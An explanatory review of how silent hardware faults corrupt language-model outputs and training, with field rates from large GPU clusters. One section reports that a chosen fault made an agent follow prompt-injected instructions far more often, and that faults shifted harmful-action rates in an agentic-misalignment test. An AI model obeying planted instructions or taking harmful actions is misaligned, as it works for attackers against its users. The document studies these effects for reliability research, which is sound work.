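The hardest failures to notice are wrong answers that read well. Wen and colleagues flipped weight bits at rates from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 and sorted the corrupted answers by type. At low rates, most contained faulty reasoning in otherwise normal language. In maths, some answers mixed languages or stopped early as the rate increased, and meaningless tokens became the main type of corruption at high rates. In coding, the change was abrupt, and above one flip per billion bits all the corrupted answers consisted of meaningless tokens.

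A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of one flip per billion bits gives about 112 flips. About seven of those would hit a top exponent bit, which is enough to explain the collapse. At the lowest rate, only about one trial in ten would contain any flip, so some of the faulty reasoning at low rates may be wrong answers the models would have given anyway.

The same problem affects Sun and colleagues' finding that "subtly wrong" answers usually outnumber distorted ones. They counted any maths answer that differed from the reference solution, which can include answers to problems that the model also gets wrong on a healthy chip. For Qwen2.5 with damaged weights, distorted outputs alone could account for nearly all of the 13.09% drop in accuracy.

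Yamamoto and Matsuura avoided this problem by counting only answers that were correct before the flip. Among all runs with a mantissa flip, the answer went from right to wrong in 0.31% of trivia runs, 0.29% of programming runs and 3.8% of multiple-choice reasoning runs. Nearly half of the harmed multiple-choice answers never reached the required closing tag, but on the other tasks every harmed answer kept the right format.

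Before injecting any faults, they also sampled 16 answers to each question. At least one sample was wrong for 11% of the trivia questions, and the bit flips harmed only the answers to these questions. Small errors thus mainly affected answers that were already unreliable, and the resulting mistakes looked like the model's usual ones.

In an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, compared 6,814 agent runs with and without faults, using three models with 27 to 30 billion weights. In each faulty run, two bits in one randomly chosen weight were flipped throughout. On smart-home tasks, one model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output grew from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens.

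Most of the extra output came from "token storms", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. In AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents, they occurred in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from one. The two Qwen models did recover from about a quarter of their malformed tool calls, for example by comparing a failed call with the tool's description and correcting it. Each of those calls would have counted as a failure in a single-answer test.

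A few faults produced valid but wrong actions, such as misreading a number or making an unjustified change to a transaction. A check of the command's format wouldn't catch these, and Rubey and colleagues don't estimate how common they are.

### Changed aims or lost competence

None of these studies found a random fault that gave a model coherent new aims or values. The closest evidence comes from Rubey and colleagues' tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. On average, random faults hardly changed how often these attacks succeeded. The largest average change for any of the three models was 1.6 percentage points.

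They then took one random fault that had caused an attack to succeed and repeated the whole test with it. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in a set of tasks based on the messaging service Slack. The agent's success rate at its proper tasks was 58%, compared with 56% without the fault. So a random fault can make a model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions without making it noticeably less capable.

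This is a lasting change in whose instructions the model follows, which matters for safety. But the agent's new goals came from the attacker, and the fault may only have made the model less able to tell planted instructions from genuine ones, an ability the ordinary tasks didn't measure. Rubey and colleagues also chose this fault for its effect, so their result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

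The same study includes Agentic Misalignment, a test that gives models opportunities to take harmful actions. With random faults, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in one model, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% in another and from 5.6% to 4.5% in the third. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

Yamamoto and Matsuura found a smaller lapse in a model whose system prompt told it to refuse requests for medical advice. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model refused but then made a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to a pillow. This happened on only two of 89 requests, and the undamaged model's sampled answers to both sometimes appeared to break the rule too. The lapse looks more like a failure to follow an instruction that the model already followed weakly than a change in its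 values.

### A comparison: software bugs in Claude's servers

Injection experiments can't show how users of a large service would experience such problems. A 2025 case gives some idea, although its causes were software and configuration mistakes, not physical faults. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models' responses between August and early September.

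The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the service sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced some outputs with odd characters or broken code, and chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. According to status notes quoted by Willison (2025), one bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month, with a greater impact in the last week.

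Anthropic found the first complaints "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". It began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The service also ran on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025), so the same model could behave differently depending on where a request went.

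A defective chip in a large service could look much the same to users, since a repeated question would probably go to a healthy chip. To see a pattern, the operator would need to know which chip had produced each bad answer, and a bad answer alone gives little clue to its cause. *Ekka* presents a system that debugs silent errors in serving software by comparing the faulty system with a trusted reference implementation. For a hardware fault, an engineer would also have to run the comparison on the defective chip, under conditions that activate the fault.

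## What happens to a model trained on faulty hardware?

A defective chip used in training can change every copy of the model, whereas one that runs the finished model can cause errors only in the requests that reach it. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that wrong results "from one buggy chip can spread and infect the entire training system".

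### From one chip to every copy

Most large training runs use data parallelism, in which each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. Each training step has three parts:

1. Each chip computes a gradient for every weight from its own examples.
2. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Every copy applies the same update to its weights.

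If one chip's gradient is wrong, the average is wrong too, and every copy makes the same wrong update. The copies stay identical, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the problem.

The program also saves the weights now and then as a checkpoint, from which training can restart. Suppose it saves one every 1,000 steps, a chip corrupts the weights at step 1,400, and the engineers notice at step 3,500. The checkpoints from steps 2,000 and 3,000 contain the damage, so the engineers have to restart from step 1,000. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU whose errors visibly affect the loss once in 10,000 steps leaves at least ten polluted checkpoints.

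Averaging gradients over N chips divides an error on one chip by N, which makes a small error negligible but can still leave a huge one. Suppose 1,000 chips should each compute a gradient of 0.02 for some weight, and a bit flip on one of them changes it to 0.08. The average becomes 0.02006, only 0.3% too high. But if the top exponent bit flips in BF16, 0.02 becomes 6.8 × 10³⁶, and the average is still 6.8 × 10³³.

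If one chip computes a NaN for a weight's gradient, the average gradient used by every copy of the model is also NaN. Unless the program skips the update, that weight becomes NaN in every copy, and no later update can repair it. According to *ATTNChecker* (2025), infinite and nearly infinite values in attention can also make a model untrainable and force a restart from a checkpoint.

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so a group of chips often splits each layer and adds up partial results during the forward and backward passes. An error in one partial result then reaches the whole group before any averaging can reduce it.

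### Clipping and the optimiser

Gradient clipping, a standard part of training programs, limits the damage from huge gradients but can also shrink the correct ones. It measures the overall size of the gradient, called its norm, as the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual gradients. If the norm exceeds a limit, often 1, the program scales every gradient down by the same factor. Suppose one wrong gradient is 1,000 after averaging, while all the others together have a norm of about 1. With a limit of 1, clipping reduces the wrong gradient to about 1 and the correct ones to about a thousandth of their proper size, so the update uses almost nothing that the healthy chips computed.

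A large enough error can erase a whole training step's work. Computing the gradient norm involves squaring each gradient, and in FP32 the square of a number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ becomes infinity, as can happen in normalisation. The norm is then infinite too, and clipping scales every gradient to zero. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao observed this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* when they injected faults on a single GPU. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs and to infinity in others. They warn that in a distributed run, one chip could erase a step's work on thousands of others.

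The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. With common settings, one enormous gradient g adds 0.1g to the first average and 0.001g² to the second. The ratio is

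0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2

however large g is. The weight therefore moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate, the basic step size, and by about 32 times the learning rate in total as the first average fades. That is a limited error for one weight. But the second average fades by only 0.1% a step, so the weight may then hardly move for thousands of steps.

If the squared gradient, g², overflows to infinity, the weight never changes again. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, a single corrupted gradient stalled training this way.

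### Fifteen defective machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on real faulty hardware. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. Some had been healthy and became faulty only after they were used for training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and ran the same training program on both. The program gives bit-for-bit identical results on all healthy machines, so any difference came from the hardware. They measured the differences at three levels.

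At the finest level, they compared the results of each attention and feed-forward computation, then replaced the defective machine's results with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Three machines made no errors in this test. The worst machine got 2.9% of the values wrong in the forward attention computation, while all but two got fewer than one in 50,000 wrong. Errors often came in bursts separated by long correct stretches. On one machine, wrong values in the backward pass differed from the correct ones by a factor of up to about 10¹³, though a relative difference can be enormous simply because the correct value is close to zero.

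For the second level, they let errors build up within one training step and then restored the correct weights. The effect on the gradient was small. The norm of its difference from the correct gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm on the worst machine, or 0.8% on the median machine.

At the third level, Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch without correcting any errors. The loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights moved steadily further from the healthy machine's. On one machine, the two sets of weights were identical until step 450 and then separated quickly. The weights separated at a similar speed on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly trigger the separation. Once one weight differs slightly, every later gradient differs slightly too,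 so the two runs would keep separating even if the chip made no further errors.

Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making the model worse. To check this, the researchers trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, further on question-answering tasks. On most defective machines, the resulting model was about as accurate as the one trained on the healthy machine. The two models answered some questions differently, but shuffling the training examples on healthy hardware changed more answers.

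| Task | Answers that differed with another shuffle | Largest share that differed on a defective machine, apart from the collapse described below |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA (maths) | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 18.7% | 17.2% |

On CosmosQA, however, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the models recovered because the spike came in the middle of training. On the third machine, the spike came near the end, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy machine. That third machine produced normal models for the other two tasks in the table, so one successful training run is not enough to rule out a defect that could ruin a later run.

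These experiments ran each model entirely on one defective machine, whereas in a large cluster healthy machines would dilute the errors. But comparing results after every computation slowed the chips down, and at least one machine made errors less often while slowed, so the first level of the study may understate how often errors occur at full load.

### Why unstable training suffers more

A follow-up study of 12 defective machines helps explain why one training run collapses and another doesn't. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) varied the learning rate and β₂, two settings that affect how stable training is. β₂ controls how long past squared gradients influence Adam's running average.

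| Learning rate | β₂ | Final loss on healthy hardware | Worst result on a defective machine | Machines with a loss more than 0.5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.6745 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.6133 | Training diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.7578 | 3.08% higher | 6 |

The high learning rate produced the best model on healthy hardware but one of the worst outcomes on defective hardware. Developers who tune a training run for speed may therefore unknowingly make it more vulnerable to hardware faults.

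The start of training was the most sensitive period. When training started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 with the same high learning rate, the worst machine finished with a loss only 0.05% higher. But with a different combination of settings, five machines ended clearly worse even though they started from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000 and the healthy run remained stable.

Larger models also activated faults that smaller ones didn't. One machine computed correctly when the model represented each token with 1,024 values (its hidden size) but made errors at 2,048. Another made no errors at 2,304 but produced NaNs at 6,144. Pei and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models keep the chip busier and contain more extreme numbers. Training on the second machine still diverged when they skipped the steps with NaNs, so the NaNs were only part of the damage.

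### Four patterns of damage

Real defective machines are scarce, and nobody can choose where their faults are. Tyagi and colleagues therefore simulated permanent and intermittent faults in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained versions with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which applied error patterns from the simulated H100 circuits. The researchers varied the step at which the fault began and the fraction of steps on which it caused an error.

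Depending on the number format and model size, 57 to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value, which is about how much repeated healthy runs differ. The damage in the other runs, and in some of these, followed four patterns:

- In "spike-and-recover", occasional NaNs make the loss jump. The program skips those updates, and the loss returns to normal.
- In "spike-and-degrade", NaNs are so frequent that the program skips most updates. The model stops learning and the loss rises.
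- In "silent degradation", the wrong numbers remain finite, so the program uses them. The loss settles at a higher level without any NaN to attract attention.
- In "gradual drift", small errors, mostly in the backward pass, build up in the weights while the loss curve looks normal.

Faults that caused an error on at most 1% of steps had no measurable effect on the final perplexity. Damage appeared at 5% and above, where a few runs did far worse than average. For FP16 runs with an error on every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, close to the fault-free 28.54, but one run in 20 ended above 192. Faults that began earlier did more harm, which agrees with the results from real machines.

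A model could be damaged even when its loss was normal. Tyagi and colleagues gave some of the larger models two language tests: filling in missing words in children's books and working out what a pronoun refers to. Models in the spike-and-recover and gradual-drift groups had close to normal perplexity but scored below the fault-free models. This is the best evidence here that faulty hardware can reduce a model's abilities without showing up in the loss. But the models were small, and scores on such tests also vary between healthy training runs, so the size of the effect in a modern model is uncertain.

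### Which number format is safest?

The answer depends on whether a crash or a silently damaged model is worse. These are the results for the smaller GPT-2:

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Finished with a changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, even though its runs crashed most often, because almost all the models that finished training were normal. A crash loses time, but the developers know about it and can return to a checkpoint. A run that finishes with a damaged model may do more harm, because people may go on to use the model. A team that mainly wanted its runs to finish would prefer FP16.

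The researchers attribute the crashes in BF16 and FP8 to the formats' narrower range. This is plausible for FP8, but BF16 has a far wider range than FP16. BF16 may instead crash because its exponent flips produce numbers so large that they overflow in later calculations, while the numbers produced by exponent flips in FP16 often stay finite.

The comparison also assumes that the chip is equally likely to make errors in every format. The four defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues compared made errors in FP32 or FP64 but not in BF16 or FP16, so the format can also affect whether a fault becomes active.

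### Forward and backward faults

The controlled studies, which differed in several ways, seem to disagree about whether training is more vulnerable to faults in the forward pass or the backward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that forward faults had little lasting effect, while backward faults could be severe. Tyagi and colleagues found severe damage from forward faults too. Xia and colleagues found that the effect of a forward fault depends on the component it hits.

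| | Altenbernd and colleagues | Tyagi and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected error | One bit position in the inputs of matrix multiplications | Patterns from simulated damaged circuits | Four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers |
| Steps with an error | 10% | From 0.1% to all | 1% |
| Measure | Loss after 1,000 steps | Crashes and final perplexity | Largest and final rise in loss |
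| Forward faults | Mostly brief effects | Often severe | Lasting in some components, brief in others |
| Backward faults | Often severe | Severe or mild, depending on the type of gradient | Severe in most components |

Altenbernd and colleagues made the smallest changes, flipping a bit in the numbers entering a multiplication and then restoring it. To find out which bits mattered, they trained a model with 60 million weights in BF16. Flips in the mantissa, the sign bit and the three lowest exponent bits didn't measurably change the loss. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised it, and flips in the top three produced NaNs. In a second test, they targeted one type of matrix multiplication at a time, and every run ended with different weights from the fault-free run, even when the loss was the same.

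The backward pass computes two kinds of gradient: input gradients, which carry information back from layer to layer, and weight gradients, which are used to update the weights. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, errors in weight gradients did little harm, while errors in input gradients or forward-pass outputs crashed about 60% of runs at comparable fault rates. They explain that averaging over the 16 GPUs dilutes a wrong weight gradient, whereas the other errors occur before the GPUs communicate.

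That can't be the whole explanation, because those earlier errors also end up in weight gradients, which the GPUs then average. The number of weights affected probably matters more. A wrong activation value or input gradient can corrupt the gradients of many weights in many layers, while a wrong weight gradient affects only one weight. Altenbernd and colleagues didn't separate weight gradients from input gradients, and they used a single GPU, so its errors weren't diluted by averaging. This may be why backward faults as a whole looked worse in their study.

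Xia and colleagues recorded both the largest rise in loss during a run and the rise that remained at the end, and the two measures ranked the faults differently. Faults in attention's values or in the feed-forward layers caused large jumps in loss that mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys caused small jumps but some of the largest lasting rises. The softmax shrinks these errors, so they have little direct effect on the loss, but the gradients are still wrong and change what the model learns. The pattern held when the researchers injected faults a tenth as often, or into a different layer.

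This may be consistent with the results of Altenbernd and colleagues, who made some attention scores as large as 3 × 10²⁰ without much lasting effect on the loss. Their fault-free runs differed by about 0.006 in final loss, depending on the random starting weights, so they could not have detected a lasting rise of 0.003, for example. Xia and colleagues could have, because their repeated fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005.

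Xia and colleagues found that backward faults were harmful in nearly every component they tested, which they attribute to gradients being small. The smaller a number is, the more of its high exponent bits tend to be 0, and flipping one of these to 1 makes the number much larger. Flipping exponent bit 4, for example, multiplies a gradient of 0.000001 by 65,536 but makes 0.01 smaller.

The studies therefore disagree mostly because they counted different things. Errors that spread widely are the concern when watching for crashes, but attention errors that barely change the loss also matter for the finished model.

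### Small models and frequent faults

The controlled studies all used models much smaller than the leading ones. The largest model Altenbernd and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion weights, and the GPT-2 models were smaller. The results also show no clear trend with model size. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault every 100 steps on average, the loss after 10,000 steps rose by 0.11 in a model with 60 million weights, 0.12 in one with 350 million, and 0.08 in the largest. This set each model back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 training steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault.

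The faults were also far more frequent than in a typical production run. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their rates as stress tests, and their results depended strongly on the rate.

| Steps with a fault in the backward pass | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

When faults are rare, the model has time to recover between them, so most of the dramatic damage in these studies probably wouldn't occur at ordinary fault rates. But some chips can have high fault rates. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective GPUs, and at least one GPU gave a wrong result every time.

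Very short training runs can show which faults cause an immediate crash, but they can't show slow damage such as gradual drift, however many runs there are. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) made over 300,000 runs for *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads in HPC Systems*, with transient faults in the forward pass, the gradients and the optimiser's stored averages. Tyagi and colleagues list that study's total computing time as more than 5,000 hours, or roughly a minute per run, while their own runs averaged about an hour and a half.

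### What engineers saw in production

Cases from ByteDance show that a defective GPU can disrupt a large training run despite this resilience. Lei and colleagues describe a run on about 10,000 GPUs in which the loss and the gradient norm spiked. Training returned to normal after engineers removed one faulty GPU and resumed the run. Averaging evidently did not dilute the error enough, perhaps because the wrong numbers were huge or because they spread within a group of chips before being averaged.

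The damage was hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU already known to be faulty, and the loss went wrong in only one run. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which engineers restarted a training run ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, not in the next two, and then in four of the remaining six, at different steps from before. The engineers suspected the hardware because a software bug would usually cause spikes at the same step each time.

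Other faults stopped the program with a misleading error message. In one mixture-of-experts model, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens among the experts. The program crashed a few operations later because the sizes of two tables no longer matched. All of the code was correct, including the line named in the crash report. Zheng and colleagues say that in such cases engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they consider the hardware.

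If the program keeps running after a fault, the damage may not show in the loss until much later. On defective GPUs, Zheng and colleagues found wrong intermediate values long before the loss changed. They also altered 10% of the values in a training run, by 1% in one test and 10% in another. At first, the loss differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. By the time a loss curve looks wrong, the last undamaged checkpoint may be from much earlier in training.

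### When a network adapts to its chip

A fault that lasts for the whole of training can also produce a network that works on the damaged chip but fails on healthy ones. Deutsch and colleagues trained the image classifier AlexNet on a simulated accelerator with one bit stuck at 0 in the circuit that handles the weights of a single multiplier. With the fault present, accuracy on the training images looked normal. When they removed the fault and tested the network on new images, its accuracy was far below the roughly 79% that a fault-free network reached, and it got worse the longer training continued.

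Their theory is that the network adapted to the fault and so did badly once the fault was gone. The position of the stuck bit suggests how this could happen. It was bit 28, one of the higher exponent bits in FP32, which is 1 in almost every weight of ordinary size. Setting it to 0 divides the weight by about 4 billion, so the damaged multiplier in effect deletes some of the network's connections. The other weights can adjust during training to compensate.

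Meanwhile, the stored weights for the deleted connections may keep changing. A weight's gradient depends on its input and on the later layers, so the program can keep computing it even when the weight has no effect on the output. The program then can't detect when the weight has moved far enough. This damage stays dormant until someone moves the network to a healthy chip, where the connections work again with weights that training never properly tested.

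The results come from one old image network with a single stuck bit, and Deutsch and colleagues were still investigating which conditions produce the effect. In a large data-parallel run, the healthy chips would also keep using the affected connections, so training would adapt the network less to one bad chip. The risk is probably greatest when a whole model trains on one faulty device.

Some researchers make networks adapt to faults on purpose. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) describes training in which each block of four numbers in the matrix multiplications has up to a 20% chance of being set to zero. This imitates hardware that detects an error and discards its last few additions. The program draws a new random pattern for every sequence of text, so the model has to cope with faults in general and can't come to rely on one particular fault the way AlexNet seems to have done.

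## How often do silent hardware faults occur in real deployments?

About one data-centre chip in 1,000 can silently give wrong results, and operators of large training clusters have found roughly one silent corruption every 2 to 3.5 million GPU-hours. Both figures are uncertain and probably too low. They also measure different things. Some field studies count defective chips, which are faults, and others count wrong results, which are errors. Reports on training runs usually count incidents in which engineers traced a problem to silent corruption.

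### Defective chips per million

Operators first noticed silent faults in ordinary processors. Google and Meta published warnings in 2021, and Alibaba published a study of its own processors in 2023. Meta's warning described the core that returned 0 for 1.1⁵³. Semiconductor Engineering puts the rate at about one machine in 1,000. A machine can contain several chips, so the share of bad chips may be lower.

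In newer figures from Google, Mitra and colleagues estimate that vendors replace about 5,000 chips per million because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The industry expects at most 100 to 500 per million. Google ran extensive tests on some of the replaced chips, and from these tests Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million can silently corrupt results. The figure varies widely between the 11 computing platforms in the study, which cover four generations of hardware.

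| Generation | Silently corrupting chips per million, by platform |
|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 318; 653; 1,175 |
| 2 | 794; 1,097; 1,605 |
| 3 | 345; 495; 1,096; 1,857 |
| 4 (newest) | 625 |

There is no steady improvement from one generation to the next, although newer chips go through more factory testing. The comparison is rough, because defects in older platforms have had more time to show up and Google's tests have changed. Mitra and colleagues also warn that some platforms may have low figures only because their tests are still immature.

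### How often a defective chip makes an error

Google tested known defective processors from two of these platforms and found a median of 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours, or one every 51 days of continuous testing. For machine-learning accelerators, the engineers added checks to thousands of real training jobs, covering 1% of the jobs' running time. The median for known defective accelerators was 916,000 per billion checked hours, or one every 45 days of checked time. Mitra and colleagues call such errors frequent because radiation causes far fewer.

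Error rates vary widely between defective chips. Zheng and colleagues found defective GPUs at ByteDance and reran on each one the workloads that had exposed it. The share of runs with a wrong result ranged from 100% on the worst GPU to one in 100 million. A few very bad chips may therefore produce most of a fleet's errors, which would put the average rate well above the median. Operators are also likely to find and remove these chips first.

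Google's two figures give a rough error rate for a whole fleet. If one accelerator in 1,000 is defective and each defective one makes an error every 1,092 hours, the fleet makes about one error per 1.1 million accelerator-hours. This assumes that the one-in-1,000 estimate holds for accelerators and that nobody removes the defective ones.

### Silent corruption in large training runs

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives the first widely quoted figure for AI training. It describes silent corruption as extremely rare on any one chip, but the run was so large that corruption was expected to affect training "every week or two". Later papers sometimes present this expectation as a measured rate. The report describes the hardware only as a large fleet of TPUs, so the figure doesn't give a rate per chip.

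Meta's figures for Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, are easier to use. Tyagi and colleagues report that Meta attributed six unexpected interruptions, 1.4% of the total, to silent corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. The count includes only corruption that stopped the run and that engineers traced to its cause.

ByteDance looked for silent corruption during model training. Lei and colleagues ran their detection system, AEGIS, on training jobs totalling 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS flagged suspicious calculations and confirmed each case by comparing two executions of the same work. It found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

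Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report that a different tool has dealt with 40 incidents of silent corruption. They describe the cluster only as large, so the incident rate can't be calculated.

### From one cluster to a larger one

The Llama 3 figures give

16,000 GPUs × 54 days / 6 events = 144,000 GPU-days per event

or about 390 years of work by a single GPU. If every GPU is equally likely to cause an event, the time between events is 144,000 days divided by the number of GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 would have one about every day and a half.

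| Source of the rate | Chip-hours per event | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 interruptions | 3.5 million | 14 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| ByteDance incidents | 1.9 million | 8 days | 19 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Google's defect and error rates | 1.1 million | 4.5 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |

The three rates are surprisingly close, given that they come from different companies, chips and methods. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the first row counts interruptions and the last counts wrong results, many of which would never interrupt anything.

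Six events are also too few for a precise rate. If silent corruptions occur independently, a count of six gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 13 for the true average. For 100,000 GPUs, that means anywhere from one event every 16 hours to one every four days. ByteDance's rate lies within this range, so the two companies' figures don't clearly disagree. The real uncertainty is larger because events aren't fully independent. A single bad GPU can cause several incidents before someone removes it, and ByteDance's 18 incidents came from only 13 GPUs.

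### Why the counts are too low

A silent corruption is counted only if it is noticed and someone traces it to the hardware. Many are never noticed. Lei and colleagues found that most of their incidents had escaped the training software's alarms, such as checks for NaN and infinity. If more than half of the silent corruptions in Llama 3's training also went unnoticed, there were more than 12, or at least one per 72,000 GPU-days.

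AEGIS may also have missed some cases. After ByteDance deployed it, other methods, such as periodically repeating a job, found only one more silent corruption in the training jobs. However, neither count would include a corruption that every method missed.

Counts of defective chips have the same weakness, because they depend on the tests used. In Zheng and colleagues' experience, the usual synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. An operator that relied on those tests alone would have at least 2.5 times as many defective GPUs as it knew about. On one of Google's main server platforms, testing before deployment found only 12% of the machines that the company eventually identified as defective.

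Other cases go uncounted because nobody examines the chip closely. If a GPU crashes a job, the operator usually replaces the GPU without a full diagnosis, which would cost more than a new chip. Mitra and colleagues note that a chip that corrupts data silently can also crash or hang. Some chips counted as visible failures may therefore have been producing wrong results for months before they crashed.

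Some figures overcount silent hardware faults. Zheng and colleagues quote a count of 6,096 "implicit errors" in ByteDance's GPU clusters over three months. These are problems in which training continues but behaves wrongly, for example with a sudden jump in the loss. Software bugs and unstable training can cause the same symptoms, so the count is not limited to silent hardware faults.

Shared definitions would make reported rates easier to compare. According to Tung and colleagues, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have joined Google and Meta in studying silent corruption through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that defines what counts as a benign, corrected, detected or silent outcome. Even with the same definitions, a company that searches harder for silent corruption will report a higher rate.

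### Other chips and other kinds of work

Silent corruption rates in one generation of chips don't reliably predict rates in the next. Among Google's platforms, the worst had nearly six times as many silently corrupting chips as the best, and two platforms of the same generation differed almost as much. Newer GPUs also do more work per hour, so if two generations have the same rate per GPU-hour, the newer one will have fewer corruptions while training the same model.

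The rate for a single GPU generation can also change as the chips age, so a cluster may show a lower rate after three months of use than it does a year later. Zheng and colleagues expect wear to affect any GPU fleet that runs under heavy load for long periods, but they say the timing depends on the GPU generation, cooling, workload and maintenance.

Fault rates from training don't apply directly to serving, where finished models answer users' requests. Serving uses different calculations and often has a less constant load, so it may activate different faults. Operators also have less evidence of a fault, because serving has no loss curve like the one engineers watch during training, and nobody knows in advance what the right answer to a request is.

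If a service runs on 100,000 accelerators and 100 are defective, about one request in 1,000 will reach a defective accelerator, assuming each request uses only one. Nearly all of those requests will still get a normal answer, because a typical defective accelerator makes an error only once every few weeks. But an accelerator that makes an error in every calculation could spoil thousands of answers a day. The average number of errors per accelerator is a poor guide to how many users are affected, because that depends mainly on how long the worst accelerators stay in service.

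Phones and other personal devices have faulty chips too. *DROIDCCT* (2026) reports on a very large set of cryptographic operations on Android devices. These operations can reveal silent corruption because a program can check whether the result is valid. Excluding results that software bugs might explain, about one RSA signature in 10 billion was bad. The paper attributes such rare failures to transient errors and silent corruption, and finds silent corruption more common on cheaper devices. One device produced 13 invalid key exchanges, probably because of faulty hardware.

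These results don't give a failure rate for neural networks on phones, because computing a signature and generating a language model's answer require very different amounts of arithmetic, often on different circuits. The researchers also identified hardware as the likely cause mostly by ruling out other explanations, without testing the devices themselves.

### Visible failures are far more common

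Most hardware problems in a training cluster cause a crash, a hang or an error message. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected (Vashishtha, 2026, *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*). About 78% of the unexpected ones had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. GPUs or their attached memory caused half of the failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. Meta attributed about one in 70 of the unexpected interruptions to silent corruption.

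Published summaries sometimes mix up these categories. Zheng and colleagues write that hardware failures occurred every 2.78 hours in Meta's run, but that is the average time between all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Hardware problems interrupted the run about once every four hours.

Individual GPUs are still fairly reliable, and interruptions are frequent because so many GPUs are used at once. Hoffman and Smith (2026) observe in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a daily failure rate of 0.01% means a failure every day. During Llama 3's training, the rate of unexpected interruptions was nearly five times as high, at about 0.047% per GPU per day.

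More recent figures come from Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio that Meta is expanding to about a million GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during the training of Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October 2026. Later changes, including firmware fixes, raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3's training had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. If Meta counted interruptions the same way both times, reliability per GPU has hardly changed, even though Prometheus uses newer hardware.

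At the same reliability per GPU, a larger cluster is interrupted more often. One interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours is one every 32 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and would be about one every three minutes on a million GPUs working on a single job.

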